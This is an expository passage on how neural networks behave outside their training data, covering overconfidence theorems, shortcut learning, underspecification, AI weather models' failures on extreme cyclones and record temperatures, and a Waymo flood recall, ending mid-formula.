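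One remedy, described in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021), is to choose the threshold from test results instead of relying on the probabilities the model reports. Engineers run the model on labelled examples it was not trained on, sort its answers by confidence, and pick the lowest threshold above which the share of right answers meets their target. In Dietterich's own unpublished experiment with handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.87 gave answers that were right 99.87% of the time, but the system declined to classify a third of the digits. With enough examples, the error rate on new cases will stay close to the target, provided those cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

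That condition did not hold for a system that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, and his group built to monitor the health of streams. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) reports that the system learned to sort photographs of insects into 54 groups and did well on a separate test set. But real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier would have assigned each of them to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried having the system decline to answer when its confidence was low. At the setting where it rejected familiar insects and accepted new objects at equal rates, both error rates were above 20%.

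In response, the group put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unusual each input is compared with the training examples, and only inputs that score below a threshold reach the classifier. In a trial with printed letters, the familiar classes were A and B, and the other 24 letters were new. The detector outperformed a method based on the classifier's confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters.

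Novelty was still a problem seven years later. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports that a network's largest raw score, before the softmax, signals novelty better than its probabilities do. On several collections of images, this score separated new classes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91. Dietterich attributes the drop in score on new classes to missing familiar features, rather than to the network detecting anything new. A network trained to recognize elephants would therefore accept an elephant with wings. He expects models trained on much broader data to help, but still lists verifiable uncertainty estimates as a goal for future research.

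Dietterich relies on monitoring as well as the detector. In an interview with AI Matters, a newsletter for AI researchers, he said that learned components will fail if the distribution of inputs changes, so their operators must monitor it. A lasting change is easier to detect than a single odd input because operators can compare the latest few hundred cases with the few hundred before them, but the model keeps answering while those cases accumulate. Dietterich's work shows how a system could manage without giving reasons, but he has not argued that it should. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project of his that aimed to make AI robust and transparent by combining anomaly detection with explanation.

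The philosopher Thomas Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working in new settings or lead the clinicians who use it to make worse decisions. By this standard, London is right if trial results carry over to settings the trial did not include, or if hospitals can tell in time when they do not. By the same standard, a system that only reports its limits is good enough if its confidence drops on the inputs it gets wrong. Experiments can test whether these conditions hold.

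## What a neural network computes far from its training data

Two well-known results differ on whether a network becomes less confident far from its training data, but both hold because "far" means something different in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes almost certain far from the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks usually become less certain and that their outputs drift towards a predictable default.

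### A patchwork of linear pieces

The theorem concerns networks built from the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias and applies ReLU to the result. The network follows one linear formula as long as the same units stay positive, and a different one when a unit switches on or off. It therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula. The number of regions is finite, so some must extend infinitely far.

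In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks to compute x². The output of a network with twelve units in a single layer is a line that can bend at most twelve times. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 made the network's largest errors about eight times smaller, mainly because the bends moved to better places. Beyond the last bend, however, the output can only continue in a straight line. If the network has matched both the height and the slope of x² at x = 3, where its training data end, and follows the line 6x − 9 from there, it gives 51 at x = 10 instead of 100. More examples from the same range would not help, and the straight line would be correct only if the true relationship were also straight.

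### Why confidence can approach certainty

Hein and colleagues' proof applies this to a classifier. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, as if turning up the brightness of a picture without limit. The points αx lie on a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region the raw score of class k is

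fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ a constant. The gap between the scores of classes k and j is then

α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so the gaps between the leading class's score and the others keep growing. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in the leading class tends to 1.

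The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, since the gap between their outputs would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition, unless its output were constant. The words "almost any" exclude the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly.

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score gap of 0.5x in its outermost region, so its confidence there is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5x)). A common correction for overconfidence divides all raw scores by a constant, and the last column shows the effect of dividing by 5.

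| Input x | Score gap | Confidence | Confidence after dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 25 | above 0.9999 | 0.993 |

The correction doesn't solve the problem, because the network still reaches 0.993, now at x = 50 instead of x = 10. Abstaining below a confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule, doesn't help either, because the network is most confident on the most distant inputs.

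Some other classifiers do not behave like this. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to the training examples x₁ to x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here the αₖₗ are learned coefficients and γ sets how fast an example's influence fades with distance. With γ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 37% of its coefficient, and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.01%. Far from every example, all the scores approach zero and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

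Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer-normalisation layer keeps the expected output bounded however distant the input. Layer normalisation, a common component of modern networks, rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size. In their experiments with small networks, the standard network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of the normalised networks soon levelled off. A bounded output can still be wrong, though, and the gap between scores can still be wide enough for very high confidence.

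### What happens with real images

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and an image therefore can't be scaled up indefinitely. To measure how much scaling high confidence requires, they multiplied images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers cut these values back to the range, the ordinary networks still gave at least 98% of the images a confidence above 95%.

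Unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on photographs from a related dataset with a hundred other classes. Both lower figures were still far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among its ten classes.

The researchers then trained the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on the related photographs it stayed at 76%. The factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the effect described by the theorem still occurred, but only at larger factors.

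### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues studied the milder effect systematically. They compared a network's outputs with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is each class's share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and a margin of error, it is the average training answer with a wide margin.

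They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them under different kinds of shift. Some test images were blurred or noisy versions of images like those in the training data. Others were sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in the training data, or pictures of skin lesions from patients in another country. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test example came from the test data. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier could not tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means that it always could.

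As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant solution, across three loss functions and different network designs. The networks that predicted a margin of error gave wider margins on strange inputs, which shrinking outputs cannot explain. The evidence from text is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift between groups of reviewers. A network is often less confident about such reviews anyway.

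This happens because training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that match the weights less well, so multiplying the two gives smaller values, and the signal shrinks further at each layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so they then determine most of the output. When the researchers calculated a network's output with the signal into one of its last layers set to zero, the result was close to the constant solution.

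Suppose, for example, that a network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and that 70% of its training examples belong to A. Its score for A exceeds its score for B by s + 0.85, where s is the signal from the input and 0.85 comes from the biases. For a familiar example of A with s = 5, the network's confidence in A is 99.7%. If the signal shrinks to 0.5, confidence falls to 79%, and with no signal it is 70%, the share of A in the training data.

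The default gives low confidence only when the classes are fairly balanced. If 95% of the patients in a training set were healthy, a network that reverted to the constant solution would report 95% confidence that an unreadable scan came from a healthy patient. A network that outputs only a single number doesn't indicate how uncertain its prediction is. As the signal from the input fades, the output moves close to the average training answer, which may look plausible.

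Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a system abstain. They set a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, and trained a network to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As the researchers added noise to the images, the system abstained more often, although they had not trained it on noisy images. It earned much more on strongly shifted data than an ordinary classifier, but that classifier almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues do not present their system as the best available method.

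They also found exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail, produced stronger internal signals and moved the outputs away from the constant solution. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age. Blurring the faces had brought its estimates closer to the default, but speckles raised them, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur. Their trend also describes averages over whole datasets, so it does not rule out high confidence on individual inputs, such as Weld's white dog.

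### Two meanings of "far"

The theorem concerns inputs that are far from the training data because their values grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues tested images with unfamiliar content and pixel values in the normal range. Magnifying an input magnifies the signals inside a ReLU network, but unfamiliar content usually weakens them. The theorem therefore matters most for inputs with no natural upper limit, such as a laboratory measurement entered in the wrong unit, while Kang and colleagues' result is the better guide for photographs.

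Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, draw the same distinction. They asked why ordinary softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images as well as it does. In the studies they reviewed, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They think simple diagrams have misled researchers, because the easiest way to draw an outlier on a two-dimensional plot is to move a point outwards, which magnifies it, and because such a plot has no complex features for a network to extract.

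One of their explanations is that a deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish its classes. They trained a network on tiny black-and-white images of digits and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had digit-like features. This supports Dietterich's view that scores drop on new classes because familiar features are missing.

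The other explanation is that training tends to arrange the classes in the last layer as tight clusters in evenly spaced directions, with a large area of low confidence between them. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in different arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digits. Every version classified more than 99% of the test digits correctly. With the evenly spaced arrangement, confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.99, but with three other arrangements it was only 0.70 to 0.74. Networks with similar test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their confidence reveals unfamiliar inputs.

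Softmax confidence still led to many mistakes in telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For networks trained on five common image collections, the average AUROC was 0.884, where 1 is perfect. Pearce and colleagues attributed 0.042 of the 0.116 shortfall mostly to unfamiliar images landing in areas of high confidence. They attributed the other 0.074 to overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same signals in the last layer. No method that uses only that layer can tell such images apart. The tests did not examine calibration. They were also fairly easy, because the unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, whereas a hospital is more likely to encounter images from a new scanner.

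### Shortcuts

Many failures happen much closer to the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

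At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule the network uses, as in Mukundan and colleagues' example of a clinic with two cameras. The training data do not favour shape. People expect the network to use shape because of what they already know about stars and moons.

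Geirhos and colleagues collected similar cases from practice. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily help, because a large dataset can contain the same coincidences as a small one.

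The drift towards a cautious default offers little protection against shortcuts, because it depends on weak internal signals and an input that contains the shortcut feature should produce strong ones. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals "a herd of grazing sheep". The speckled faces may be a similar case, if the network did rely on texture to estimate age.

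### Equally good models that disagree

If a shortcut predicts the answer well in the training data, any network trained on that data is liable to learn it. Other failures depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave very differently under new conditions.

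They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start, and an infection lasts D days. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so they determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

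Two curves can nearly match within the range of the training data and differ greatly outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so a little noise in the data makes them impossible to tell apart. But at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

In neural networks, the arbitrary choice can be as minor as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images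 did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. On pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

Confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two versions that differed only in their seeds had almost identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth, so a check on the first four would not have shown which version to trust on the fifth. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, but performance varied more between the ten versions than the researchers would expect from the small sample alone.

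These results complicate the comparison with drug trials. Unlike two batches of a drug, which contain the same molecule, two runs of the same training procedure can produce models that differ in ways the original test did not measure. If a hospital retrains a model after a trial, the trial's result may not apply to the new version under conditions the trial did not cover.

Disagreement between models can also be useful, because it shows where the training data don't determine the answer. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports on 100 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. Their predictions varied widely where there were no training data. When the researchers added slight random noise to the training inputs, which spread the examples over a wider range, the networks behaved much more predictably.

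### Almost every new input lies outside the examples

Many researchers assumed that neural networks do well on inputs inside the convex hull of their training data (interpolation) and badly on inputs outside it (extrapolation). The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training examples. For a single measurement, such as age, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest. If this assumption were true, engineers could use the hull as a natural boundary and distrust the network's outputs for anything beyond it.

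Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this boundary is useless for data with many dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point will probably fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if N is greater than

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, but in experiments on three image collections, the share of test images inside the hull also fell quickly towards zero as the researchers included more pixels. Yet networks classify most images outside the hull correctly, so an image's position outside it cannot be what makes a network fail.

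How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data may still matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images, but at an average distance of only 10% of the hull's diameter. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected to measuring this in raw pixels. He found that four to eight numbers were enough to summarise the outputs of the 128 units in the last hidden layer of several small networks. In this compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull.

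Even there, the hull was a poor guide to errors. Distance to the nearest training example was a better guide, because the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly when that distance was small. Bonnasse-Gahot tested only simple networks on ordinary test images, so his results do not show how well distance works after a shift. A distance measured inside a network also leaves out any feature the network does not use. If a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, an empty meadow may lie very close to its training examples of cows.

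## Failures measured in weather forecasting, medicine and driving

It is usually hard to tell whether a gap in training data caused a system to fail in use, because nobody can rerun events with the gap filled. Weather forecasting comes closest to allowing this, because researchers can delete one kind of event from a detailed archive of past weather, train a model on the rest and compare its forecasts with those of a model trained on the full archive.

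Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. Running the model repeatedly on its own output extends the forecast to several days. The archive, ERA5, is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

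### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested whether a network could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. They measured strength by air pressure at sea level, which falls as a storm intensifies. In about a quarter of the training samples, which covered 1979 to 2015, the lowest pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This threshold roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. They prepared five training sets.

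| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Far too weak |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that region | Partly successful in that region |
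| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that region | Partly successful in that region |

They trained five models on each set from different random starting weights, for 25 models in all. The random set was a control. It had the same size and mix of seasons as the set without strong cyclones, so a difference between models trained on the two sets could not come from having less data.

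The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which is roughly how Category 5 storms appear in ERA5. Each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, was a severe test because its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day. The models trained on the full and random sets forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering. Their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

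Sun and colleagues stress that the models gave no signal that the forecast was wrong. Five separately trained models made the same mistake from every starting point, and forecasters often treat agreement between many runs as a reason for confidence. Agreement between models therefore doesn't rule out a gap in the training data, although disagreement can reveal one.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models trained without strong cyclones had some success for about a day, until the real pressure approached 988 hPa. The forecast storm then almost stopped intensifying. When a forecast began after the pressure had fallen below that level, the models predicted that the storm would weaken. Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards familiar values in other networks. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation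 had become unstable and was about to break down.

The usual scores did not reveal these failures, so a weather service that compared only those scores would have had no reason to prefer one model to another. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on average, both over the globe and over the tropics. They also did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the models trained on everything.

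### Which storms count as similar

The training data of the models that failed included many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, some as low as those in Category 5 cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its winds strengthen markedly as its pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from another source and can have very low pressure with light winds. Checking whether a pressure reading lay within the global range of the training data would therefore not have flagged the storms that the models got wrong.

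Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms there, they did about as well as the models trained on the full set. In the North Atlantic, the models trained without that region's strong cyclones also did far better than those trained without any strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly encode location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining shortfall may simply reflect the smaller number of strong storms in the training data.

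A possible safeguard is to check whether a forecast obeys the laws of physics. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, whether or not the models had trained on strong cyclones. This particular check would have flagged the good forecasts along with the bad ones.

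Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of extreme weather, partly because each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect other AI weather models that learn the same way to fail too, but accept that some types of extreme weather may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined more models and more kinds of weather, but didn't retrain any of the models. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed at a place on land went beyond anything recorded there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at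 one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based model. HRES calculates the weather from equations of motion. Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all forecast lengths, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller errors for temperature at most of them. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

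The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that could never predict a temperature above the old record would show this pattern for heat, with an error of at least 1°C when the weather beat the record by 1°C and at least 5°C when it beat it by 5°C. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as behaving as if they had a soft ceiling of this kind. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by much less, and its errors on cold records hardly depended on the margin.

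Judging forecasts only on extreme events is known to favor models that exaggerate, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. They also found that the AI models tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same archive. A forecaster who consulted all three would therefore have gained less than from three models that erred independently.

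This study is weaker evidence about the cause than the cyclone experiment. Each AI model produced a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 or 40 metres per second, the best single forecast for minimising squared error is 30, even for a model trained on plenty of examples of both. Some of the underestimation could therefore come from the training objective. Sun and colleagues' control group avoids this problem because all their models had the same objective and differed only in their training data.

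### Newer models and a storm generator

Probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, avoid some of this smoothing. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, which runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points. The test covered 178 tropical cyclones of at least Category 1.

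To score the predicted paths, the researchers turned each model's forecast positions into a probability map and read off the density at the storm's actual position. They could compare 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave the actual position a higher density than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of these storms, and a version of GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. The advantage was smaller for storms from 2021 to 2023, at 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3.

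The 2025 forecasts were less successful at predicting strength. FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak over short and medium forecast lengths, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. The range of forecasts from FGN and GenCast was also often too narrow. With 49 well-calibrated forecasts, the true wind speed should be above them all about 2% of the time and below them all about 2% of the time. It fell outside the range of both models more often than that, particularly on the high side, so they were overconfident and tended to miss the dangerous winds. The physics-based ensemble's range was often too wide.

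These results conflict less with the earlier ones than the 90% figure suggests. A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, and even the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones predicted paths well. The new models therefore did best on the part of the problem with plentiful training data. Both studies found errors in strength, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong cyclones from training, so a complete lack of examples cannot explain the weak winds in their study. Another possible explanation is ERA5 itself, which underestimates peak winds. FGN and GenCast were trained further on sharper data, but the strength of their storms remained closer to that in ERA5.

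Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to forecast record-breaking weather poorly too, because they are trained on the same archive. The cyclone benchmark shows that the newer models can be very useful for the kinds of storms in their training data, including uncommon ones, but it does not establish whether they can forecast records well.

StormGen, a model that generates hourly rainfall for southeast Texas, produced a different result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) removed 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained the model on the rest. They gave the model the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations per storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a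 factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

StormGen thus produced storms beyond its training data, which the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones could not do. But the researchers had instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, although they did not specify its duration or peak. FourCastNet received no such instruction and had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a cyclone would become exceptional. StormGen's task was also easier if some of the withheld storms combined a duration and a peak that had appeared separately in its training data. The two models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but StormGen's success suggests that a network can sometimes generate an unprecedented event without being able to predict one.

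StormGen's output also needs checking against real totals. The model generated 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rain at the start of the storm. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours, averaged across two Houston watersheds, was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. An engineer testing flood defences might accept storms that are about 60% too wet, but a city deciding whether to evacuate would need to know how likely such storms were. Tsao and colleagues say the model needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate those probabilities.

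### A good score from the wrong evidence in medicine

Medical researchers can rarely isolate the cause of a failure as clearly. A new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, scanners and treatments, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which difference caused it. The pneumonia network that Geirhos and colleagues described is unusual because its shortcut is known. It recognised the hospital from marks on the X-ray.

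Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays. Hospital A treats severe cases, and 40% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B. A network could ignore the lungs, identify the hospital and report that hospital's pneumonia rate as each patient's risk. It would be perfectly calibrated on these data. Among pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, it would rank 59% correctly and give equal risks to another 39%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.79, which could be mistaken for moderate diagnostic skill.

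At a third hospital, where 10% of patients have pneumonia and the X-rays carry the same marks as hospital A's, the network would predict a 40% risk for every patient. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and the predicted risk would be four times the actual rate.

Separate scores for each hospital would expose the shortcut before anyone used the network at a third hospital, because the AUROC is already 0.5 within hospital A and within hospital B. Similarly, a separate score for Category 5 storms exposed a failure that the global average had hidden. Both checks depend on somebody knowing which groups to separate. The right groups would have been harder to choose for D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease system, whose versions differed clearly only on images from a new camera.

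### A driverless taxi in a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected driving system.

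Waymo has not said that a lack of flooded roads in the training data caused the failure in April, and the recall report leaves the field for the cause blank. Two months earlier, Waymo (2026) had announced a simulator for events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", and one of its published examples was a flooded street with furniture floating in it. The recall report does establish that the car detected the danger. The fault lay at least partly in the system's response, since on faster roads it could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not by itself have corrected this.

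Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when the cars could drive, using weather information and changes to their maps. Like London's proposal for medical AI, this restriction works only if someone notices when conditions change. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that in May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo told the local newspaper that such alerts were only one of its sources of weather information, but did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

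Asking a person for help has limits too. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, but when the same rare event affects a whole fleet, every extra request makes the others wait longer. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

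## Whether wider training removes the problem

FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms much better after training on strong cyclones from another ocean than after training on no strong cyclones at all. This suggests a simple remedy of leaving less out of the training data. A model trained on nearly everything people have written, photographed and recorded would meet few inputs unlike its training examples, and its general skills might let it handle those few.

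### The argument for breadth

Developers can widen the training set so that it covers inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar. A fox is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, but not to one trained on a billion captioned photographs. Wider data also discourage a network from relying on shortcuts. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will make many errors in training if enough of the photographs show cows on beaches.

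A stronger claim is that wider training teaches general skills. A model trained on algebra, programming, law and chess can lower its loss on all of them by learning procedures that help with each, such as trying an approach, checking the result and going back after a mistake. Those procedures might still work on a task unlike anything in the training data.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, connect this optimism to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 for broad learners that get their rules from data instead of from built-in expertise. They also give the statistics behind it. Take a learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among all those that fit its n training examples. If the true rule takes k bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate on new cases is at most

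(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

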